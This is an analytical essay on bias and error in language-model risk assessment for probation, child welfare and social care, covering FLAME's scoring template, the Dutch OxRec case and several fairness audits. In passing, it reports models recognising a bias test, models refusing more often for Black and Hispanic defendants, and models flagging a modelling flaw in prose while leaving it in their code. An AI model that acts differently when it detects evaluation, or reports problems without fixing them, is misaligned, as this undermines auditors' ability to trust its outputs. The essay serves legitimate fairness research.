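All of this depends on the quality of the expert labels. A social work student can judge from a note whether it describes progress, but even an expert can't tell from FLAME's row of coded fields whether the client needs treatment. Correcting the estimate towards that expert's opinion would only make it agree with another guess, so the experts would need to interview the clients. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) instead combines several imperfect labels, including those from three language models. That could save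 money, but models that share a false assumption, such as that single people lack support, may all give the same wrong label.

Even a perfect correction applies only to the caseload as a whole. In the example, the agency would learn that 30% of its clients need treatment, but its files would still contain 70 people wrongly labelled as needing it and 90 whose need the model had missed. Someone would have to assess clients individually to identify these people.

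## Poverty, schooling and neighbourhood as signs of risk

A label can be correct and still be a questionable reason for watching someone more closely. Even if a man did leave school after grade 9, an agency still has to decide whether that should raise his risk score. In FLAME, Li and colleagues largely made that decision when they wrote the template for inferring risk levels, which lists eight items and the points each one adds.

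### Two men with the same record

Suppose two men have identical criminal records, and neither has ever had a drug problem. The first has unstable work and money trouble, and receives public assistance. He left school after grade 9 and lives in a high-crime area. The second has a steady job, enough money and a high school diploma, and lives in an area with less crime.

| Item | Points in the template | First man | Second man |
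|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 if unstable | 1 | 0 |
| Finances | 1 for financial difficulty, 1 more for relying on assistance | 2 | 0 |
| Education | 1 for less than grade 12, 1 more for less than grade 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Family and marriage | No fixed amount, for dissatisfaction or social isolation | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs | 1 for any drug problem, 1 more for heroin | 0 | 0 |
| Living area | 1 if high-crime | 1 | 0 |
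| Age | 0.3 if under 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | 0.3 if male | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **6.3** | **0.3** |

Scores up to 4 count as moderate risk, scores from 4 to 7.5 as high, and scores above 7.5 as very high. The first man is therefore rated high risk and the second moderate. None of the eight items covers criminal history, which makes up ten of the 54 items on the LSI-R.

An adult can score at most 8.3 points from the items with fixed amounts, and six of those points come from work, money, schooling and address. If the second man had a heroin problem, he would score 2.3 and still be in the lowest band. The same disadvantage can also count twice. In Li and colleagues' example, FLAME infers low socioeconomic status from unstable work and little schooling. If the model then treated low status as a sign of financial difficulty, the unstable work would add a point under employment and help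 to add another under finances.

These totals come from the written rules, and FLAME's actual scores could differ. The template lets the model adjust several items "if needed", and the client's profile may mention the offence or earlier convictions, which the model could take into account. Only running the fine-tuned model on both men's records would show how far apart it scores them. Li and colleagues suggest that FLAME identified very-high-risk people so much better than the conventional classifiers partly because it first worked out each client's socioeconomic status, but they did not test this explanation separately.

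Their data also give some reason to doubt the point for unstable work:

| County | No job | Full-time job | Rated highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 4.8% | 85.7% | 32.0% |
| DuPage | 32.3% | 49.7% | 24.3% |
| Will | 59.2% | 38.2% | 2.3% |
| Peoria | 92.0% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

The counties with the most unemployment have the fewest people in the highest risk category. This doesn't prove that unemployment lowers risk, because the counties may admit different kinds of people or fill in the forms differently, and within each county people without jobs may still have higher scores. But a template that adds the same point for unemployment in every county would raise scores most in Peoria, where assessors gave the highest rating least often.

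### What an address adds

None of the eight items mentions race. But suppose 60% of one racial group and 20% of another live in high-crime areas. The item for living area then adds an average of 0.6 points to the first group's scores and 0.2 to the second's. The items for schooling and public assistance can have the same effect, and because these disadvantages often occur together, the same people tend to get several points. Li and colleagues' search for racial terms could not detect these effects.

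It is also unclear how FLAME identifies high-crime areas. Li and colleagues describe the public data in their prompts as information about the socioeconomic status of zip codes and don't mention crime figures. If the prompts contained none, the model would have to infer crime from poverty, and a poor client in a poor but safe area would still get the point for living in a high-crime area.

A client's address affects the needs FLAME infers as well as the risk score, since FLAME's features became significantly less useful without the zip code data. Li and colleagues give no figures for this loss. They rightly present the result as evidence that context is valuable, but it also means that FLAME infers some things about a client from facts about the client's neighbours.

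### The older dispute

Lawyers and criminologists were arguing about such signs of risk long before language models were involved. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2013) reported that at least eight American states were bringing risk scores into sentencing. Most of the instruments counted employment, age and gender, and many counted education. Starr objects to using demographic, socioeconomic and family variables to decide whether someone goes to prison and for how long, though not to prediction itself, and thinks nearly the same argument applies to parole.

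Starr argues that the US Supreme Court has rejected treating poverty as a predictor of crime in sentencing, even if statistics support the link. Pacific Standard's *Punished for Being Poor* connects this argument to *Bearden v. Georgia*, a case about a man who had lost his job and could not pay what he owed. Starr adds that the instruments can have a racially unequal effect even when they leave out race. That effect is harder to challenge in an American court than the explicit use of race would be. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1976 ruling that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another.

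The rest of Starr's case is about evidence. A risk instrument estimates the average reoffending rate of people with similar characteristics, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them. Starr found no reason to believe that the disputed variables improve predictions by more than a trivial amount. A judge choosing between one year in prison and two also needs to know how the extra year would change a person's risk, which a risk score doesn't provide.

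Starr also ran a small experiment in which people recommended sentences for two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime. Without risk scores, participants tended to give the lower-risk defendant the longer sentence, apparently because that version of the crime seemed more blameworthy. When they saw the scores, they tended to give the higher-risk defendant the longer sentence. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, so the result is only suggestive.

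The developers of one widely studied tool, by contrast, list the exclusion of important background predictors among the reasons why existing tools perform unevenly (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022, *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice System*). This can be tested for a particular tool by training it with and without the disputed variables and comparing the results. Even a clear gain in accuracy would need careful interpretation, because if police patrol poor areas more heavily, a poor man is more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and his address will help to predict the arrest.

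### OxRec in Dutch probation

Fazel and colleagues were defending OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Its developers trained it on data from 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 the service used it more than 43,500 times a year. The Dutch version has 13 inputs, including education, employment, income and a neighbourhood score. It produces a probability of reoffending and a risk category, which both go into the officer's report and can reach the court.

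The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the probation service's risk assessment tool in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The service had dropped migration background from the tool because using it would have been direct discrimination. But in 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the tool's neighbourhood score could bring ethnicity back in, since some neighbourhoods have many more residents with a migration background than others. The minister replied that the score selected people by socioeconomic status and not by ethnicity. Neither the minister nor the probation service gave evidence that selecting by socioeconomic status could not also select by ethnicity.

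The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both the neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its framework allows a public body to use such variables only if they substantially improve the tool, there is no reasonable alternative, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Nobody had tested OxRec without the two variables, and the inspectorate found that the probation service had not met these conditions. It concluded that the service's use of the variables was prohibited.

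The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimated probabilities by only 0–2% on average. If the effect is that small, the score probably doesn't improve the tool substantially, so it fails the first condition. A small change can also matter to someone near a boundary between risk categories. OxRec classes a probability of general reoffending above 50% as high risk, so two points could move a person from 49% to 51% and into the high-risk category.

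The government's later defence was more careful. In written answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending and accepted that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. The service will remove a variable only if it finds the resulting distinction unjustified. The state secretary knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance because the inspectorate had not investigated how the scores affected advice or sentences.

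More attention went to the inspectorate's estimate that OxRec had given the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases, usually one that was too low. This figure comes from a simulation of all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, many of which may be rare in practice, so it is not the share of real people who got the wrong category. The errors came from how the tool was implemented rather than from the disputed variables. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and entered a wrong weight for drug problems, and the probation service had left out two of the original inputs. The service has paused the tool and aims to bring it back once it has made the improvements.

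A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended in June 2026 that public bodies stop using data to profile people. It warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a prohibited distinction, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). But ending such profiling would not by itself make decisions equal. WODC's *Verdachten met zwakkere sociaaleconomische positie krijgen hogere straffen* (2026), from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, reports that suspects in a weaker socioeconomic position get heavier sentences on average. The researchers don't consider this necessarily unlawful, since Dutch judges may take personal circumstances into account. Because of this sentencing disparity, criminal history, the obvious replacement for socioeconomic items, may carry some of the same disadvantage.

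### Why an inference is harder to remove

OxRec's developers had published its formula, so its critics could examine it. Van Dijck could find the neighbourhood score in it, and the inspectorate could look up how much each answer should count. When a feature is recorded as a column, an engineer can delete it, retrain the model and measure the change in accuracy.

To remove migration background from OxRec, its developers gave everyone 30.75% of the variable's weight, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners with a migration background. The inspectorate objects that they should have retrained the model, since each weight depends on the others. Retraining would probably improve the predictions, but it could also increase the weights on income and neighbourhood, which would then partly substitute for migration background.

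In FLAME, "low socioeconomic status" is a phrase in the client's profile, which the model reads at every later step, rather than a variable with its own column or weight. Deleting the employment field might not remove the phrase, because the model could still infer low status from schooling, housing or zip code. Instructing the model not to mention status might remove the phrase without stopping status from influencing the later steps.

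The support columns can also preserve the inference, because FLAME chooses programmes partly on the basis of work, schooling and address. If an agency deleted employment, education and zip code from the downstream model but kept the three support columns, those columns would still carry much of the same information under names that sound more acceptable.

Removing these factors thoroughly would mean taking the relevant fields out of the profile, rewriting the 40 baseline rationales, regenerating the 3,000 synthetic ones and repeating the fine-tuning. The agency would then have to vary clients' circumstances and check that the output no longer changed.

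### Inferring what an agency chose not to collect

Li and colleagues argue on ethical grounds for inferring sensitive facts instead of collecting them. Whether their argument holds depends on why the agency didn't collect the facts. If the questions would have been distressing or taken too long, inference spares people the interview. If the agency thought that such facts should not affect its decisions, inferring them defeats that purpose, and the inferred facts are probably less accurate than collected ones.

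A person can refuse to answer a question, or can explain that he is between jobs and has savings. He can't do either if he doesn't know that a model has inferred he is poor. One could reasonably reply that case managers make the same guesses without writing them down, and that a written inference at least gives him a chance to object. But he has that chance only if the agency keeps the rationale and shows it to him.

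Existing rules don't clearly cover a language model that derives a forbidden or unlisted fact from permitted inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that several American state regulations list the risk factors officials may consider, such as age, sex and number of prior convictions, and that some policies contradict one another on demographic features. A list of permitted inputs works well when a tool uses only what it is given.

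### Offering help and raising supervision

The best argument for recording poverty and poor schooling is that an agency can do something about them. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, a test of OxRec in another country, argues for risk tools, particularly where they are linked to interventions on factors that can change. In the example of the two men, the first would drop from 6.3 to 3.3, and so from high to moderate risk, if he found steady work, got out of financial difficulty and no longer needed assistance. He could not shorten his criminal record. If the agency ignored his circumstances, it might never offer him a course or help finding a job.

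This argument supports using the facts to offer help. It gives much less support to using them for closer supervision, which takes up the man's time, gives him more ways to break a condition and leaves him just as poor. Starr's objection covers prison and parole decisions, so it doesn't apply to offering him a place on a course. Supervision falls in between, because a breach can lead to custody.

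FLAME uses the same facts to score a client's risk and to match him to programmes. The first man's schooling adds two points to his risk score and also qualifies him for the education programme. His money trouble and reliance on assistance add two more points, but none of the ten programmes offers financial help.

Information that an agency collects to help people can also reach staff who investigate them. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may later have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the national auditors found in 2025 that staff who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. A parent who sought help by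 admitting confusion about the rules might therefore have been giving evidence to an investigator.

This crossover is part of FLAME's design, because the downstream model uses the inferred needs to predict whether a client will complete the programme or have it revoked. An agency that wanted to use the inferred needs only to offer help would have to keep them out of that model and away from the staff who set supervision levels. It would also have to let clients decline that help without penalty.

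## Measuring differences between groups

Li and colleagues found no racial terms in FLAME's rationales. They also compared the racial make-up of its predictions with that of the recorded data and reported that the two were similar, but gave no figures. They concluded from both checks that the language model's own biases had not carried over into its inferences.

A system can pass both checks and still be wrong about one group far more often than about another. In this invented example, a model classifies 800 clients as high or lower risk, and its rationales never mention race.

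| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 400 | 400 |
| High risk in the records | 200 | 200 |
| High risk according to the model | 200 | 200 |
| High risk according to both | 180 | 120 |
| Share of recorded high-risk clients the model misses | 10% | 40% |
| Share of other clients the model wrongly labels high risk | 10% | 40% |

Each group accounts for half of the high-risk labels, as in the records, but the model makes four times as many mistakes about group B. The totals don't show this because, in each group, the model wrongly labels as many people high risk as it misses. To find the difference, Li and colleagues would have to compare each prediction with that person's record and calculate error rates for each group.

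Labels can match the records perfectly and still be unfair. Suppose past assessors rated 50 members of group B as high risk but would have rated the same people as moderate risk if they had belonged to group A. A model that matched every record would repeat all 50 ratings and pass both of FLAME's checks. The labels for "supports likely needed" can't be compared with the records, because the data contain no recorded needs.

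### An audit of housing predictions

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) measured error rates by group in data on 471 homeless people whom a nonprofit's outreach workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the highest level of housing each person reached by 2021: still on the streets (0), another temporary placement such as a hospital (1), a shelter or transitional housing (2), or permanent supportive housing (3).

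Two Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters, received each client's recorded fields as text, including age range, race, gender, the number of earlier contacts and the highest placement before 2019. Some versions of the prompt added a language model's summary of the client's earlier case notes. The researchers also trained a random forest, a conventional classifier, on the fields alone.

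The summaries condense what outreach workers wrote, so they are not inferred features. Llama also predicted the placement without a downstream model. The audit is therefore weak evidence about FLAME's features, but its measures would suit FLAME, which also predicts one of four outcomes.

Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts each level for a group with how often it predicts that level for everyone:

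d(c, g) = | P(Ŷ = c | A = g) − P(Ŷ = c) |

Here c is a placement level, Ŷ is the predicted level, A is an attribute such as gender, and g is one group, such as women. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who actually reached that level, where Y is the true level:

d(c, g) = | P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, A = g) − P(Ŷ = c | Y = c) |

For each measure, Lee and colleagues calculate both the mean and the largest of a group's gaps across the levels. For equality of opportunity, they leave out any level that nobody reached. In the invented example above, the statistical parity gap is zero. The equality of opportunity gap is 0.15 for each group, because the model identifies 90% of high-risk clients in group A and 60% in group B, compared with 75% overall.

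The gaps in this table are for equality of opportunity.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Llama 17B, prompt only | 0.331 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Llama 17B with summaries | 0.470 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Llama 70B, prompt only | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B with summaries | 0.308 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Fine-tuned 70B | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
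| Fine-tuned 70B with summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned 70B, earlier placement stressed | 0.697 | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| Fine-tuned 70B with both | 0.686 | 0.060 | 0.470 |

The fine-tuned 70B model was the most accurate and had the same mean gap as the random forest, 0.071. Adding summaries reduced its mean gap to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers also stressed the highest placement before 2019, the most predictive field in the random forest, the mean gap rose to 0.060 and the largest gap to 0.470, with no change in accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that stressing past placements can reinforce past inequality in access to housing. This is plausible, but stressing the same field without the summaries made the gaps smaller.

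A model can also have a small gap between groups because it performs poorly for all of them. The 70B model with only a prompt had the smallest mean gap in the table, but it classified about 23% of clients correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels.

All of these differences are based on very few people. The researchers held back 15% of the clients for testing, which is about 71 people. The full dataset has roughly four men for every woman, so if the test set has the same ratio, it contains about 14 women. If they were spread evenly over the four levels, there would be three or four women at each, and one more correct prediction would raise the women's true positive rate at that level by 25 to 33 percentage points. A gap of 0.470 could come from a single woman, if she was the only one at her level and the model misclassified her but correctly classified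 47% of everyone there. Adding summaries lowered accuracy from 0.702 to 0.686, a difference of about one client.

The formula can also make a difference between men and women look smaller than it is, because it compares each group with the overall rate. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the men who reached permanent housing and 50% of the women. With four men for every woman, the overall rate is 74%, so the gap is 0.06 for men and 0.24 for women. The average gap is 0.15, half the actual difference of 0.30. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they combined the groups' gaps into the single figures in their tables, so the size of the underlying differences is unclear.

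Their charts show lower true positive rates for women than for men in most models, especially the fine-tuned ones. Racial differences were smaller. The researchers attribute the gender difference to the shortage of women in the training data, but adding synthetic records of women, generated from the real ones, did not consistently help. FLAME's data have a similar imbalance, with women making up 20% to 25% of participants in each of the four Illinois counties.

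The models mostly did worse for women, but they did not mention race or gender when the researchers asked them to justify their predictions. FLAME's keyword search also found no mention of either.

### Predicting reoffending with the models of 2024

An attempt to remove bias can change much more than the gap between groups, as *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) shows. The study gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, all since superseded, short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data for Broward County. The models had to predict whether each person would commit another crime within two years. They scored risk directly, with no inferred features.

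According to the records, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended, and all three models predicted reoffending more often than that. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. But Black defendants had the highest recorded rate and received the most "yes" predictions, almost 50% more than either other group. The group the models treated worst therefore depends on whether one measures the excess or the total.

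Stating a defendant's race changed the models' accuracy, with no clear pattern across models or groups. Mallari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), as finding no significant difference, which conflicts with this result. Ganguli and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate how harmful abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and they oppose using language models to predict reoffending.

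Mallari and colleagues then added an instruction to ignore protected characteristics and to treat discrimination as illegal. Llama predicted "yes" far less often, and its accuracy fell in almost every version of the test. GPT-4o mostly stayed the same or improved, while Mistral became more accurate about white defendants and less accurate about Black ones. The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often, and refusals were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants.

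A collapse like Llama's can look like progress on a fairness measure. If a model predicted that nobody would reoffend, its false positive rate would be zero for every group, but it would miss everyone who did. The opposite failure can also be spread evenly across groups. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested models that interpret images as well as text on bail decisions, and all but one were right less than half the time. The models refused bail to most of the people who should have received it, whatever their race or gender, and reported high confidence in about 68% of those wrongful refusals.

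### Changing only race or gender

Comparing error rates between groups means comparing different people, whose cases may differ in many ways. A counterfactual test compares a case with a copy of itself in which only the person's race, gender or another group marker has changed. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, gives the formal condition for passing:

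P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

A is the group marker, a is its real value, a′ is the altered value, and X is everything else in the record. The probability of each possible output, y, should be the same for both values of A.

If a researcher tested FLAME this way, some of its recommendations would change by chance. Suppose changing clients' recorded race altered 90 of 1,000 recommendations, and rerunning the original records altered 85. There would then be little evidence that race mattered. The second figure is called the noise floor, and many audits leave it out. In a medical study, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a language-model agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt.

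Young and Matthews (2026) cite that result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and measure the noise floor in their own audit. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. Some versions stated race and sex directly, and others signalled them only through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Results varied much more between configurations. The share of responses giving the same white male reference patients the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. The evidence on opioids is less conclusive than the evidence on pain ratings, because a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out group differences of about 20 percentage points.

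The best recent test of frontier models also found little difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. The models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to count as established. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a position, at least as much as any measured effect of race or gender.

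These results are reassuring about names in fairly clear-cut cases, but a probation file may be less clear. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on emergency calls and found bias when the seriousness of an incident was ambiguous. The bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority obvious. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, while racial bias was stronger in English. FLAME's few coded fields leave a lot open to interpretation, so they may be more like the ambiguous calls.

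Most of these audits look at race and gender, but the same method works for poverty. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that a small model, LFM 7B, gave significantly different judgments depending on whether the defendant was penniless or had a million in savings.

### Gender in summaries of care records

Rickman ran a counterfactual test on real social-care records from a London local authority. A language model rewrote 617 descriptions of older people's needs so that each had a male and a female version. Rickman kept only pairs with matching sentence and word counts, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

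Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in word use or in the topics it included. Google's Gemma showed many. These are the counts of some words in Gemma's summaries:

| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") and a man's by describing the man. It was more likely to describe a woman as coping "despite" her impairments and a man as "unable" to do things. In one pair of summaries based on the same facts, the man's listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

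Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 made-up diagnoses in about 1.6 million checks. The differences came mostly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries, so someone checking one of those summaries for false statements would probably have found none.

Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose needs look milder could receive less. In probation, the same pattern might make men look riskier, or make women less likely to get a treatment place. A language model that inferred needs from such summaries would also have different evidence about men and women. Both models date from 2024, so the more lasting finding is how much two similar models can differ. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists the same uneven emphasis by gender among the risks of using language models in policing.

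### Race in child-protection notes

*Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) studied 3.1 million notes from one American county. The county already had a model that used 818 recorded variables to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers rebuilt it with an extra 1,000 features, which were counts of words in the notes. These features didn't come from a language model's reasoning, but they show what can happen when a risk model uses text.

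The table gives error-rate gaps in percentage points, calculated as the rate for Black children minus the rate for white children.

| | Recorded variables only | With notes added |
|---|---|---|
| False positive gap, all 14,417 test cases | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| False positive gap, the 4,133 cases with notes | 2.72 | 6.17 |
| False negative gap, all test cases | −2.87 | −4.00 |
| False negative gap, cases with notes | −0.92 | −4.44 |

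Field and colleagues concluded that the notes did not increase overall racial disparities, and the first row supports this conclusion. But most of the children had no notes, and among those who did, the false positive gap more than doubled. The notes gave the model new information only about these families, so an agency should care at least as much about this result as about the average.

The new model tended to predict higher risk simply because a child had notes. For children with notes, its false positive rate rose from 32% to 40%, while the share of removals it missed fell from 41% to 30%. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on whether the removals were justified, and Field and colleagues warn that past removals may reflect racial bias.

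Simple extraction produced a clearer disparity. The researchers tested four tools that find people's names in text, and all of them missed a larger share of Black clients' names than of white clients'. In notes on open cases, the widely used tool spaCy found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of white clients'. The best tool found 96% and 98%. These tools predate current language models. If a caseworker used spaCy to search for relatives who could take in a child, the tool would be more likely to miss a Black child's aunt than a white child's, and the Black child might be placed with strangers instead.

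A difference in average scores is harder to interpret than a difference in errors. *The Accuracy Trap* used a language model to score how far 583 Toronto families had departed from their service goals, and the average scores varied significantly between parts of the city. Families in some areas may really have had more difficulty, or fewer services to help them. The model may also have misread notes from some areas more often, as Moon and colleagues found it did with longer cases. Only comparing the scores with human readings in each area could distinguish these explanations.

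### What a changed name leaves the same

A counterfactual test detects a model's response to the particular marker that the researcher changes. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race by name, by dialect, through an earlier conversation or by stating it outright. Across 14.8 million prompts, they measured how each cue shifted the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2, compared with a prompt without a cue.

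The shifts had an average correlation of 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled a Black user and a white user, but only 0.66 when two different types of cue signalled the same race. The type of cue therefore affected the shifts more than the race it signalled. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. An agency that tested only names could easily reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested dialect.

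A model can show more bias when a prompt states someone's group openly than when the prompt only implies it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when a prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it contained text in the dialect.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on disguised versions of the test, in which the candidates also differed in quality. They could not determine whether recognising the test had changed the models' answers, because the models also ranked candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

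In real case notes, an officer's wording can also differ by race. Field and colleagues found that notes about Black families more often used "whooped" where other notes used "spanked", partly because caseworkers quoted what people had said. Changing the race field or the name would leave such words in place. Some records can't sensibly be changed. Rickman excluded any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions such as a past mastectomy. Domestic violence is common in probation and child-protection work, so excluding it there would remove many of the cases that matter most.

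The test also holds a person's circumstances fixed. If Black clients more often live in areas that FLAME's template scores as high-crime, changing only their recorded race would not remove those extra points, and FLAME could still pass. Comparing error rates might reveal the effect, but only if police and courts had not biased the recorded outcomes in the same way.

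## From a prediction to a place on a programme

The help people receive distorts recorded outcomes, as do the actions of police and courts. If an agency's services keep a family out of trouble, the data will show that the family did well, and a model trained on those data may rate similar families as low risk. Through this decision dependency, an accurate model can direct help away from the people who need it.

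### Families who look safe because services worked

In this invented example, a child-welfare agency receives reports about 1,000 families. Screeners "screen in" half of the families, opening investigations into them, and close the reports on the other half. The investigated families also receive services, which greatly reduce their risk of another report within six months.

| | Screened in | Screened out |
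|---|---|---|
| Families | 500 | 500 |
| Would have another report without services | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Actually have another report | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |

A model of recorded outcomes ranks the screened-in families as safer, with a 10% risk of a repeat report against 20% for the other group. Its predictions are right as long as screeners keep making the same decisions. But if the agency follows the ranking the next year and investigates only families like those in the second column, repeat reports from the first group, which is no longer investigated, rise from 50 to 200. If services cut the second group's risk by three quarters, as they did for the first group, its reports fall from 100 to 25, and the total rises from 150 to 225.

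A screener needs to know what would happen to a family without an investigation. Let T be 1 for a screened-in family and 0 for a screened-out one, X the recorded features, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome without intervention. The model above estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for families with features X. The target is E[Y(0) | X], their average outcome without intervention. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a screened-in family, but under certain assumptions

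E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

and a developer can estimate the target by training only on screened-out families. The assumptions are:

- **Consistency and no interference.** A screened-out family's recorded outcome is its outcome without intervention, and decisions about other families don't affect it.
- **Conditional ignorability.** Among families with the same recorded features, the screener's decision is unrelated to what would happen without services. This fails if screeners respond to something the data leave out, such as fear in a caller's voice.
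- **Overlap.** Every kind of family had some chance of being screened out.

If screeners had investigated every family like those in the first column, there would be no overlap, and no method could recover the 40% from the data. If they had also screened out 50 similar families, about 20 of them would have had another report, revealing the true risk. Ignorability is harder to check, because the data can't show what the screeners knew but didn't record.

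*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found the problem in records of more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers trained one model on all the recorded outcomes and another only on screened-out cases. The first model rated a larger share of the screened-out cases as high risk than of the cases that had led to investigations, services or removal of the child. If half of all cases were screened in, as in the county at the time, the first model would have screened out nearly half of those in which the child later entered foster care, while the second would have screened in 73% of them. A conventional test against recorded outcomes nevertheless favoured the first model.

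Decision dependency can also distort measured differences between groups. Suppose a model flags 100 Black children and 100 white children, all of whom would have another report without help. The agency helps 60 of the Black children and 30 of the white children, and the help always works. The records show 60 false positives among the Black children and 30 among the white children, although all 200 predictions were correct. Coston and colleagues found a similar effect in the Allegheny data. Their better model looked poorly calibrated by race when they compared it with recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to have received an intervention. The problem disappeared when they estimated outcomes without intervention, so adjusting the model to correct it could have created a real disparity.

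### Whether language models notice the problem

An agency might ask a language model to write the code for its prediction model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models account for decision dependency when writing such code. Their experiment provides no direct evidence about features that a language model infers from a file.

They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, on tasks in child welfare, healthcare and job training. Each prompt described a dataset, showed ten rows and asked for code to predict an outcome. With seven levels of guidance and 30 repetitions of each prompt, the models produced 9,240 responses. The researchers accepted code that trained only on people who had received no intervention, or that corrected for the intervention in one of two other valid ways.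 These are the results without guidance:

| Setting | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 |
| Job training | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 |

The child-welfare prompt stated that screened-in families had been referred for counselling, home visits and case management, so the models had the information they needed. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 34 correct programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote none, although it mentioned the problem in 28 of its 30 responses. Across the five newest models, 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem in the text but didn't fix it in the code. In 63 of those 86, the text included a warning that the code would not estimate risk without intervention, but an analyst who only ran the code would not have seen it.

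The models probably did better on job training because researchers have used that dataset for decades to study this problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included some of that work.

A plain description of the setting, with no formulas, raised the newest models' score to 448 out of 450 across the three tasks. The earlier models got just over half right with the same help. This is encouraging, but the description mentioned that outcomes might depend on the screening decision and that screening in might protect families, and an analyst who writes that has already noticed the problem. The figure of 34 out of 150 is a better guide to what happens when the analyst has not noticed it.

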